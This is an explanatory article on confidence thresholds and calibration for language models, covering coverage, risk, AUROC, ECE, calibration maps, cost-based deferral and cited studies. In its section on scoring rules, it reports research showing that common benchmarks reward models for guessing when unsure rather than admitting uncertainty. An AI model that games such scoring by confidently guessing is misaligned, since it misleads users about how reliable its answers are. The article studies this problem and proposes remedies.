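# What a calibrated confidence threshold means, and whether it carries over to new tasks

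## What is a confidence threshold, and when is it calibrated?

A confidence threshold is the minimum score at which a system gives a model's answer without a check. The model assigns each answer this score, called a *confidence score*, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the score is below the threshold, the system either defers the question to a person or abstains, giving no answer. Researchers call this selective prediction. It can be useful because a model that makes too many errors overall may still be reliable on its most confident answers.

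*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) describes one such system. Shen ran Qwen2.5-14B, a language model small enough for a laptop, on TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in which common misconceptions point towards wrong answers. The model gave a letter as its answer and a whole number from 0 to 100 as its confidence. Shen corrected those numbers with a formula fitted on 200 questions with known answers, and set the threshold at 0.702. On one question, the model stated 100, the correction lowered this to 0.94, and the system answered correctly. On another, about domestic violence law, the model stated 90, the correction lowered this to 0.696, and the system sent the question to a person. The model's answer was wrong. Without the correction, the model's confidence would have been above the threshold on both questions.

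### Ten answers, by hand

The ten invented answers below, listed in order of confidence, illustrate the standard quantities. The last two columns give the result of setting the threshold at each row's confidence, so that the system answers that row and every row above it.

| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | yes | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | yes | 30% | 0% |
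| 0.93 | no | 40% | 25% |
| 0.90 | yes | 50% | 20% |
| 0.88 | yes | 60% | 17% |
| 0.85 | no | 70% | 29% |
| 0.80 | yes | 80% | 25% |
| 0.70 | no | 90% | 33% |
| 0.60 | no | 100% | 40% |

*Coverage* is the share of inputs the system answers. *Risk* is the error rate among those answers, and *retained accuracy* is one minus the risk. At a threshold of 0.90, the system answers five of ten questions and gets one wrong, so coverage is 50%, risk is 20% and retained accuracy is 80%. In Shen's test, the threshold of 0.702 gave 43.6% coverage and 14.2% risk.

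An operator usually starts from a *risk budget*, the highest risk they will tolerate. If the budget is 20%, the operator can subtract it from 1 and use 0.80 as a *preset threshold*, one chosen without looking at any answers. The operator can also derive a preset threshold from how bad an error is compared with a referral. Alternatively, the operator can label some examples and pick a *fitted threshold*, one that keeps to the budget on those examples. Operators usually pick the lowest such threshold because coverage can only fall as the threshold rises, so the lowest one lets the system answer the most questions.

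On these ten answers, the preset threshold of 0.80 gives eight answers at a risk of 25%, which is over budget. The fitted threshold of 0.88 gives six answers at a risk of 17%. Risk does not fall steadily as the threshold rises, because there is a wrong answer at 0.93. Someone who lowered the threshold from the top and stopped when risk first exceeded the budget would choose 0.95, which gives half as many answers as the fitted threshold. Ten answers are far too few to fit a threshold on.

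*Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly drawn correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one (ties count as half). The six correct and four wrong answers in the table make 24 pairs. The correct answer has higher confidence in 20 of them, so the AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving every confidence in the table would leave it at 0.83, but no answer would then reach the preset threshold of 0.80.

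### Where the number comes from

Researchers can estimate a language model's confidence in several ways. *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models* (Geng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) groups these methods by how much access they need to the model.

Someone with access to a model's internals can estimate its confidence from token probabilities. The model generates text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer, usually with an adjustment for length. A low probability doesn't necessarily mean low confidence in the answer, because a sentence can also be improbable when the same fact has many wordings. A variant called P(True) shows the model its own answer and uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True". One can also train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from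 the network's internal activations whether the answer is correct.

Without that access, one can still use the number the model states or the agreement between several sampled answers to the same question. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt for a stated number, in which the model must give a whole number from 0 to 100, with 25 meaning a random guess among four options.

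These sources can give very different values for the same answer. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), mean stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than mean confidence from token probabilities on the same questions, and 60 to 78 points higher than accuracy. There is also no settled ranking among the sources. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two model families on 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well (AUROC 0.956 and 0.937), while agreement with three further samples did much worse (0.765 and 0.790). One model repeated four of its nine wrong answers in every sample. Yet *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work in which probes reached an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8 on items where stated confidence was near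 chance. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the choice of measurement can reverse whether stated or token confidence looks better, even when the answers are the same.

The wording of the request for confidence matters too. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked again with equivalent prompts, 4% to 9% of the decisions at a threshold of 0.8 flipped. So a threshold is specific to the method used to obtain the confidence number, including the prompt.

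A threshold is also calibrated for a particular model. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave several frontier models the same 41 questions about a folder of financial documents, three times each. Anthropic's Fable 5 stated a confidence of 90 or more on 97 answers, averaging 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put all 123 of its answers in that range, averaging 98.5, and 82.9% were right. The exact gap is uncertain because the sample is small and the automatic grader sometimes rejected correct answers in an unexpected format. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found a similar difference in a larger comparison, where models had to name the author of a text. The Claude models were underconfident, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% on average and was right 5% of the time. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026)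 found that for five of six models on an author-age task, stated confidence did not help identify which answers were correct, although average confidence differed reliably between models.

### Calibration

What would make a 0.9 mean the same thing everywhere is *calibration*, an idea with roots in weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated, in the definition that Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, uses, if it rains in the long run on 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%, and likewise for every other value. For a model that answers questions the condition reads

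$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If a model is calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 answers it gives with confidence 0.8 to be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) defines this probability over a joint distribution of inputs and correct labels, so a model can be calibrated only relative to some population of questions.

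A model can also be calibrated without distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Dawid points out that a forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain as the forecast every day would be calibrated. A model that stated 0.60 for each of the ten answers above would be perfectly calibrated on them, but its AUROC would be 0.5, and any threshold would accept all ten or none.

A *reliability diagram* makes departures from calibration visible. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence and plots the accuracy of each bin against its mean confidence. Calibrated confidence gives points on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. The plot does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a dramatic-looking gap may concern very few of them. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) takes the bin sizes into account. With $n$ answers in bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

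$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where acc is the share correct in the bin and conf its mean confidence. With ten bins of width 0.1, each including its upper edge, the top bin of the small table holds four answers with a mean confidence of 0.96. Three are correct, so the gap is 0.21 and the bin contributes 0.4 × 0.21 = 0.084. All the bins together give an ECE of 0.297. With five bins of width 0.2 the same answers give 0.257.

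This dependence on bins is a known weakness. ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins and Guo and colleagues use fifteen, so small differences in ECE between papers mean little, though large ones can still be informative. Across the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench*, all tested on the same 200 questions, ECE ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a higher ECE of 0.513 on harder material. They had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. Its mean stated probability of success was 0.617, but its observed success rate was 0.103. The ECE almost equals the difference between these two numbers, which can happen only if confidence exceeded accuracy in practically every bin.

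A low ECE can make a confidence signal look more useful than it is. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found that stated confidence in five Qwen2.5 models looked well calibrated because it clustered near the models' overall accuracy, much like the forecasts of Dawid's monotonous forecaster. Agreement between samples had a worse ECE but separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better.

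### Correcting raw confidence

If events that a forecaster gives a 30% chance happen 20% of the time, one can read the forecaster's "30%" as 20%. Dawid calls this a common suggestion and traces it to a 1958 paper by Cox. A *calibration map* is a function that makes this kind of correction, converting *raw* confidence into *calibrated* confidence. One fits it on a *calibration set* of labelled examples. Three such maps are standard.

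*Temperature scaling* has a single parameter $T > 0$. For a raw confidence $c$,

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(c) = \ln\frac{c}{1-c}, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A $T$ above 1 moves every confidence towards one half. For example, a raw confidence of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. With $T = 2$, the odds become their square root, 3 to 1, so the calibrated confidence is 0.75. For a classifier with many classes, Guo and colleagues instead divide the network's raw outputs by $T$ before turning them into probabilities.

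*Platt scaling* maps a raw confidence $c$ to $\hat{c} = \sigma(a \operatorname{logit}(c) + b)$, where the slope $a$ and the shift $b$ are fitted. The shift can lower a raw confidence of 0.90 to below 0.5, which temperature scaling cannot do. Shen's threshold of 0.702 is based on this map.

*Isotonic regression* fits the non-decreasing step function closest, in squared error, to the observed outcomes (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). It assumes no formula, but it gives all answers on one step the same confidence.

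The maps can greatly reduce calibration error. For a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, Guo and colleagues cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26% by fitting one temperature; isotonic regression cut it to 4.99%. In Shen's results, the extra parameter in Platt scaling helped with Gemma3-1B, a very small model that had an ECE of 0.687 on school science questions. Temperature scaling reduced this to 0.262, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.030. But the model was right only 25.5% of the time and its AUROC was 0.516, so the calibrated score closely matched the model's accuracy but was not much use for choosing which questions to answer.

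In each of these cases, the test questions came from the same source as the calibration set. In that setting, a threshold of 0.9 is useful if the answers above it are correct at least 90% of the time on average, because an operator who can tolerate a 10% error rate among those answers can set the threshold before deployment. What does calibration guarantee about the answers above a threshold, and under what conditions?

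Another open question is whether a threshold stays calibrated on a new *task*, meaning a change in the source of the inputs, the prompt or the rule for what counts as correct. Sánchez also gave the models a quiz on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98 on both the charts and the financial documents, but it was right 97% of the time on the charts and 83% on the documents. A threshold of 0.90 would have accepted all of its answers on the documents.

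## What does calibration let you read from a threshold?

According to Shen, a threshold of 0.9 after calibration means that accuracy on the retained answers is near 90%, so operators can set thresholds from their risk tolerance without labelled data from deployment, "though only per task". Shen adds this limit because all five models tested exceeded the risk budget when thresholds set on school science questions were used on TruthfulQA.

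Choosing a threshold "without labelled data" still requires someone to have labelled the calibration set. Shen fitted a separate map for each pair of model and task. The operator does avoid more labelling when the tolerance changes. A clinic that lowers its error tolerance from 10% to 5% can raise its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 and keep the same map. An operator who has kept the labelled questions could also fit a new threshold on them, so for a single operator the benefit may be small. It is larger when many users with different tolerances share one system, or when errors on some questions are more serious than on others.

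Shen's threshold of 0.702 was fitted. The preset threshold for the 20% budget in that test would have been 0.80, but risk stayed within the budget at 0.702 too. This is possible because answers above a threshold are, on average, more accurate than answers at it.

### Accuracy at the threshold and above it

Let $C$ be the calibrated confidence of an answer, and let $Y$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Of the answers with $C = 0.9$, 90% are correct, but a system with a threshold of 0.9 also gives every answer with a higher confidence. Averaging over all the answers at or above a threshold $\tau$ gives

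$$P(Y = 1 \mid C \ge \tau) = E[C \mid C \ge \tau] \ge \tau.$$

If calibration is exact, the accuracy of the retained answers equals their mean confidence, which cannot be lower than the threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, retained accuracy is therefore between 90% and 100%, so Shen's "near 90%" is a fair description, although 90% is the minimum. At a threshold of 0.5, retained accuracy could be anything from 50% to 100%.

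Suppose a model's calibrated confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The mean confidence above $\tau$ is then $(1+\tau)/2$, and coverage is $2(1-\tau)$.

| Threshold | Coverage | Accuracy at the threshold | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.8 | 40% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | 75% |

Suppose an operator will accept an error rate of 10% among the answers the system gives. A threshold of 0.9 gives an error rate of 5%. Lowering it to 0.8 still meets the limit and doubles the number of questions the system answers. The extra answers, with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, are wrong 15% of the time. The overall rate stays within the limit because the answers above 0.9 are wrong only 5% of the time. A threshold of 0.8 is fine if the operator cares about the overall error rate, but if every user should have at least a 90% chance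 of a correct answer, the threshold has to be 0.9.

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove a general version of this in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. For a risk budget $\lambda$, the rule with the highest coverage answers whenever the probability of error is below $\lambda + b$, where $b$ is zero or positive and depends on the distribution of inputs and labels. In the example above, $\lambda$ and $b$ are both 0.1. They note that finding $b$ is hard because it requires knowing that distribution. Calibrated confidence makes it much easier, because you can sort unlabelled inputs by confidence and lower the threshold until the mean confidence above it falls to $1 - \lambda$.

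This procedure uses up the whole budget, so it leaves no room for miscalibration. The ten invented answers in the previous section have a mean confidence of 0.857. An operator with a 20% budget who trusted those numbers would accept all ten, expecting a risk of 14%. The actual risk would be 40%, compared with 25% at the preset threshold.

### Deriving a threshold from costs

A preset threshold can also come from costs instead of a risk budget. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for rejecting inputs in pattern recognition. In the cost-based form that Franc and colleagues trace to Chow, the system abstains when the expected cost of its answer exceeds the cost of abstaining.

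Suppose an error costs $E$, a referral costs $D$ and a correct answer costs nothing. An answer with calibrated confidence $p$ then has an expected cost of $(1-p)E$, and answering is cheaper than deferring when

$$(1-p)\,E < D \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > 1 - \frac{D}{E}.$$

If an error costs \$50 and a referral costs \$5, the threshold is 0.9. The threshold depends only on the ratio of these costs, so they can be in any unit. If a referral costs as much as an error, the system should always answer.

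Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a formula for any choice between two actions. Let $c_{1}$ be the cost of answering and $c_{0}$ the cost of deferring, each with a superscript for whether the model's answer is right or wrong. The threshold is

$$p^* = \frac{c_1^{\text{wrong}} - c_0^{\text{wrong}}}{c_1^{\text{wrong}} - c_0^{\text{wrong}} + c_0^{\text{right}} - c_1^{\text{right}}}.$$

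Setting both deferral costs to $D$ gives $1 - D/E$ again. Elkan uses bank loans to explain why the two costs should be equal. A published cost table for a German credit dataset assigned a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one. But a refusal has the same effect on the bank's money in both cases, because the bank never finds out which kind it refused. The missed profit is already counted when refusing is compared with approving the loan. Likewise, a reviewer's time costs the same whether or not the model would have been right. An operator who treated referrals of wrong answers as free would get a threshold of $E/(E+D)$. With $E = 50$ and $D = 5$ this makes little difference (0.91 instead of 0.90), but with $E = 10$ and $D = 5$ the threshold would be 0.67 instead of 0.50.

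Costs can also vary from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to approve a credit card payment. It loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% on a legitimate one. Refusing is worth \$20 if the payment is fraudulent and costs \$20 if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore approve a \$100 payment if the probability that it is legitimate exceeds 0.85, and a \$1,000 payment if it exceeds 0.96. A single fitted threshold would not suit both payments, but the bank can compare a calibrated probability with the threshold it calculates for a payment of any size.

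A threshold derived from costs does not depend on how the confidences are distributed, while the best threshold for a risk budget does, so the two can differ for the same system. In the evenly spread example, suppose an error costs 10 and a referral costs 1. At a threshold of 0.9, the system answers 20% of questions with a 5% risk, so the average cost per question is 0.1 for errors plus 0.8 for referrals, or 0.9. At a threshold of 0.8, which uses a 10% risk budget in full, the average cost is 0.4 for errors plus 0.6 for referrals, or 1.0. Deferring every question also costs 1.0, so at these costs the 0.8 threshold would be no better than having no model.

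### Writing the threshold into the scoring rule

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to language model benchmarks. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can therefore raise the score but never lower it, so a model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise similar model that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks reviewed in the paper gave no credit for "I don't know".

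They propose adding an instruction to each question that states a confidence target $t$. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right expects to gain from answering when

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p(1-t) > (1-p)t \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > t.$$

The penalty for a mistake is 1 point for a target of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 (although the paper prints 2), and 9 points for 0.9. This is equivalent to the cost rule. Compared with a correct answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a mistake loses $1 + t/(1-t) = 1/(1-t)$ points, so the ratio $D/E$ is $1-t$ and the threshold is $t$.

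If the penalty were unstated, developers would have to guess how cautious a model should be, and no single model could be best for every penalty. If the instructions state the target, one model can in principle do well at every target. The model also applies the threshold itself, without reporting a number for an outside rule to check. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and suggest testing it by comparing accuracy and error rates across targets. Current models may not be behaviourally calibrated. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), an earlier method that trained models on targets in the prompt did not make them behave differently for different targets.

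### Escalating to a larger model

The cost rule above gives every referral the same cost, $D$. If the reviewer, whether a person or another system, is wrong with probability $e$, the expected cost of a referral is $D + eE$ and the threshold falls to $1 - D/E - e$. With $D/E = 0.1$ and a reviewer who is wrong 7% of the time, the threshold is 0.83 instead of 0.90. This assumes that the reviewer's error rate is the same on every question the system might refer.

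*UCCI* (Kotte, 2026) makes a similar assumption about a larger model. The task was to extract details such as camera and lens from search queries in a photo management system. A 4-billion-parameter model handled the easy queries, and the system escalated the others to a 12-billion-parameter model. The raw score came from the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position in the output. Kotte used isotonic regression on 22,500 labelled queries to turn this score into a probability that the output contained an error. This reduced ECE from 0.12 to 0.03.

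Kotte proves that, among rules that use only this score, escalating every query above some error probability is the cheapest way to reach a target accuracy. The proof has three assumptions:

- The large model costs more to run than the small one.
- The large model is equally accurate whichever queries it receives.
- The system has the true calibrated error probability.

The second assumption is the most doubtful, since queries that are hard for the small model may be hard for the large one too. Kotte tested it and found that the large model had a micro-F1 score of 0.928 on the escalated queries and 0.932 on all queries. Micro-F1 gives partial credit when only some of the details are right. So the assumption held well on this one narrow task.

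Kotte fitted the threshold on another 15,000 labelled queries instead of reading it directly from the calibrated probabilities, choosing the cheapest threshold that kept micro-F1 at 0.91. Setting it in advance would have been difficult because the calibrated probabilities estimate whether the whole output is exactly right, while micro-F1 allows partial credit. Isotonic regression keeps queries in the same order apart from ties, so a threshold fitted on the raw score could have escalated almost the same queries. The savings are therefore hard to attribute to calibration itself.

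Kotte reports that the system cost 31% less than using the large model for everything, but this probably overstates the saving. The cost formula includes only the large model's cost for an escalated query, even though the small model must first score the query. The reported costs imply that the system escalated about 53% of queries. Adding the small model's cost for those queries reduces the saving to about 13%.

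### How far off can a threshold be?

Calibration is never exact in practice. The *true calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy at each exact value of confidence, without bins:

$$\varepsilon = E\,\bigl|P(Y=1 \mid C) - C\bigr|.$$

The difference between retained accuracy and mean retained confidence is an average of these gaps over the retained answers only. In the worst case, all of the calibration error falls on those answers and goes in the same direction, so

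$$\bigl|\text{retained accuracy} - \text{mean retained confidence}\bigr| = \frac{\bigl|E[(Y-C)\,\mathbf{1}\{C \ge \tau\}]\bigr|}{P(C \ge \tau)} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{\text{coverage}}.$$

Even with a calibration error of 0.03, the accuracy of the accepted answers can differ from their average confidence by 30 percentage points at 10% coverage. For example, suppose a model gives 10% of its answers a confidence of 0.95 and only 65% of those are correct, while its other answers all have confidence below 0.9 and are perfectly calibrated. The calibration error is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.9 would expect a risk of 5%, but the actual risk is 35%.

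The bound is weakest at low coverage, and a strict risk budget usually requires a threshold that gives low coverage. In Shen's TruthfulQA test, the calibrated confidence had an ECE of 0.071 and the system answered 43.6% of questions. If that ECE is the true calibration error, accuracy on the answered questions could have differed from mean confidence on them by up to 16 percentage points.

The evenly spread example shows how much calibration error a risk budget allows. With a 10% budget, a threshold of 0.8 has no slack, so any calibration error could push risk over the budget. A threshold of 0.9 has 5 points of slack at 20% coverage, so it tolerates a calibration error of up to 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, the most of any threshold. In general, for a budget $r$ in this example, the preset threshold $1-r$ is the safest, because its extra caution lets it tolerate a calibration error of up to $r^2$.

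An error of 0.01 is very low, though. The lowest ECE in Shen's results was 0.014, and Kotte's was 0.03. At those levels, calibration alone cannot guarantee that any threshold in this example meets the 10% budget, although the actual risk may well be within it. For medical-style treatment decisions, *Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (2022) concludes that even slight miscalibration can be a reason to change the threshold that turns a predicted risk into a decision.

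Reported ECE values can also be lower than the true calibration error, because gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel out within a bin. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, shown here with round numbers. A model gives three quarters of its answers a confidence of 0.74, and all of these are correct. It gives the remaining quarter a confidence of 0.76, and all of these are wrong. With bins of width 0.1, every answer falls in the same bin, where accuracy is 0.75 and mean confidence is 0.745. The binned ECE is 0.005, but the true calibration error is 0.385. A threshold of 0.75 would accept all the wrong answers and none of the correct ones.

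This cancellation is harmless if the threshold lies on the edge of a bin, because the system then keeps or rejects each bin whole. Binned ECE can also be too high, since random variation in small bins looks like miscalibration. Rossellini and colleagues prove that if confidence varies continuously, as token probabilities do, no method can reliably estimate the true error for every distribution. The problem is less serious for stated confidence, because Shen's models used only about 20 different values per task on average. With enough answers, one could compare confidence with accuracy at each value.

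### Calibration measures for decisions

ECE adds up the gaps between confidence and accuracy at every level of confidence. Someone choosing a threshold needs less, because the result depends only on the average gap among the answers above the threshold. For this reason, several researchers have defined forms of calibration based on decisions.

*Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studies forecasts of a quantity rather than a yes-or-no outcome. A hospital, for example, might make a scheduling decision based on whether a forecast falls above or below a cutoff. They found that forecasts can be calibrated on average and still give the wrong expected loss for such decisions. *Threshold calibration* is a stronger condition that is necessary and sufficient for the predicted loss of every threshold decision to match the actual loss. In tests on hospital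 scheduling and resource allocation, it improved the loss predictions without making the decisions worse.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) defines *decision calibration* for predictions over several classes. The forecaster chooses a set of loss functions, each representing a possible user. The predictions are decision-calibrated for that set if each user can correctly compute the expected loss of their decisions before seeing any outcomes, and no user would do better by following the rule meant for another user's losses. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the second guarantee to a wider class of losses.

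For a system that answers or defers, the predicted loss at a given threshold equals the actual loss if and only if the mean confidence of the answers it keeps equals their accuracy. An operator who never changes the losses assigned to wrong answers and deferrals needs this to hold at only one threshold. Full calibration at every value of $p$ lets the operator change those losses later.

*Cutoff calibration error*, which Rossellini and colleagues introduced, covers all thresholds at once. It is the largest value, over all intervals $I$ of confidence, of

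$$\bigl|E[(Y - C)\,\mathbf{1}\{C \in I\}]\bigr|.$$

For the ten answers in the previous section, the interval from 0.60 to 0.93 gives the largest value. The seven confidences in it add up to 5.66 and three of those seven answers are correct, so the cutoff calibration error is (5.66 − 3)/10 = 0.266. Answering above a threshold $\tau$ corresponds to the interval from $\tau$ to 1, so the earlier bound still holds with cutoff calibration error in place of $\varepsilon$. Cutoff calibration error is never larger than the true calibration error, so the new bound is at least as tight.

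A small cutoff calibration error also limits how much an operator could gain by correcting the confidence further. Rossellini and colleagues show that no correction that keeps the answers in the same order can reduce the expected loss at any threshold by more than twice this error. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) shows that the converse also holds, up to a square: if the possible gain is small for every loss function, this error must be small too.

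Unlike the true calibration error, cutoff calibration error can be estimated from labelled examples for any distribution, but guaranteeing an accurate estimate takes many examples. With $n$ examples, the estimate is within $(20 + \sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)})/\sqrt{n}$ of the true value with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 95% probability and 200 examples, this margin is about 1.6, which is useless for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. Reducing the margin to 0.03 would take about 560,000 examples. The constants in such proofs are usually conservative, so real estimates are probably much more accurate than the bound guarantees. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proposes another measure meant to be possible to estimate and useful for decisions.

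Rossellini and colleagues prove that using isotonic regression as the calibration map brings cutoff calibration error towards zero as the calibration set grows. Platt scaling does not always achieve this, even with unlimited data, because the true relationship between confidence and accuracy may not follow its formula. Both results assume that the calibration examples come from the same population as the questions the system will answer.

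## What can calibration not do for a threshold?

Calibration makes the accuracy above a threshold predictable, but it doesn't ensure that any answers reach the threshold. A model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.70 is perfectly calibrated, like Dawid's forecaster who gave the same forecast every day. A preset threshold of 0.9 would accept none of its answers, and any threshold up to 0.70 would accept all of them at a risk of 30%. An operator who can tolerate a risk of at most 10% would have to send every question to a person.

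Now suppose the questions fall into two equal groups, and the model is right on 95% of one group and 45% of the other. Confidences of 0.95 and 0.45 would also be perfectly calibrated, and overall accuracy would still be 70%. But the AUROC would be 0.80 instead of 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.9 the model would answer half of the questions at a risk of 5%.

In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) deliberately built an uninformative confidence score. They estimated a popular image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 labelled photographs and used that one number as its confidence on 40,000 others. The ECE fell from 9.42% to 0.18%, while temperature scaling only reduced it to 2.59%. Accuracy stayed at 85.14% because the predictions had not changed. Ranking methods only by accuracy and ECE would therefore put this one first,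 and Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little else. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes, does reveal the problem. It worsened from 22.73 to 27.51 (multiplied by 100), and AUROC would also reveal the problem.

Switching to another calibration measure would not have helped. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) reports that, on every earlier calibration measure, always predicting the base rate scores at least as well as reporting the true probabilities.

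### Ranking invariance

A calibration map gives equal confidences the same corrected value, so it cannot turn the uninformative model into the useful one. Shen proves more generally that a strictly increasing calibration map leaves every achievable pair of coverage and risk unchanged, a result called ranking invariance.

Let $g$ be the map and $c_i$ the raw confidence of answer $i$. For any raw threshold $\tau$,

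$$c_i \ge \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad g(c_i) \ge g(\tau),$$

so a threshold of $g(\tau)$ on the calibrated scale keeps exactly the same answers. Conversely, take any calibrated threshold that keeps at least one answer, and let $s$ be the lowest raw confidence among the answers it keeps. Since $g$ is increasing, every answer with a raw confidence of $s$ or more also passes the calibrated threshold, so a raw threshold of $s$ keeps the same answers. Coverage and risk depend only on which answers the system keeps, so both scales offer the same choices. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order.

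Calibration can change which answers a preset threshold accepts. For the ten invented answers from the first section, temperature scaling with $T = 2$ lowers mean confidence from 0.857 to 0.736, which is closer to their accuracy of 0.60. A preset threshold of 0.80 accepted eight answers at a risk of 25% before scaling, and accepts only the top three at a risk of 0% afterward. Both results were already in the original table, and scaling only changed which one a threshold of 0.80 gives. The fitted threshold for a 20% budget moves from 0.88 to 0.73 and still accepts the same six answers.

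So a strictly increasing calibration map benefits operators who preset their thresholds, but not those who fit them on labelled examples.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how far a system falls short of a perfect ranking, which would accept every correct answer before any wrong one. For a model with accuracy $a$, a perfect ranking gives a retained accuracy of 1 at any coverage up to $a$, and $a/c$ at a higher coverage $c$. On the ten answers, a perfect ranking would let the system answer six questions without an error. The actual ranking gives one error in six, whatever the temperature.

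In tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE of three image classifiers but left this shortfall almost unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the shortfall most, because averaging can change the order of the answers.

Classifiers with three or more classes are an exception, because dividing their raw outputs (logits) by $T$ can change which of two inputs has the higher confidence. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with three classes. On the first input, the top logit is 1 higher than each of the others. On the second, it is 0.1 higher than one and 3 higher than the other. At $T = 1$, the confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At $T = 3$, they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now ranks higher.

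They expect such swaps to be rare, but the effect is not always negligible. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that a temperature of about 15 lowered a classifier's AUROC from 0.841 to 0.789. Swaps don't occur with a single stated confidence, because the formula for that case is strictly increasing.

### How well do small models rank their answers?

Since calibration cannot improve the ranking, a threshold is only as useful as the ranking the model already provides. Shen measured this for eleven models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each model stated its confidence on TruthfulQA and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Shen used 200 questions from each task for calibration and tested on the remaining 1,271 from ARC-Challenge and 617 from TruthfulQA. Calibration and testing together gave 25,168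 predictions.

Shen first had to shuffle the answer options in TruthfulQA, because the version used listed the correct option first in all 817 questions. A model that always chose the first option would have scored 100% before the shuffle, but that strategy scored 24.8% afterward.

The table gives six of the 22 combinations of model and task.

| Model and task | Accuracy | Raw ECE | ECE after Platt scaling | AUROC |
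|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.060 | 0.477 |
| Llama3.2-3B, TruthfulQA | 41.6% | 0.425 | 0.036 | 0.468 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ARC | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.015 | 0.554 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.071 | 0.629 |
| Gemma3-12B, ARC | 89.2% | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.509 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ARC | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.655 |

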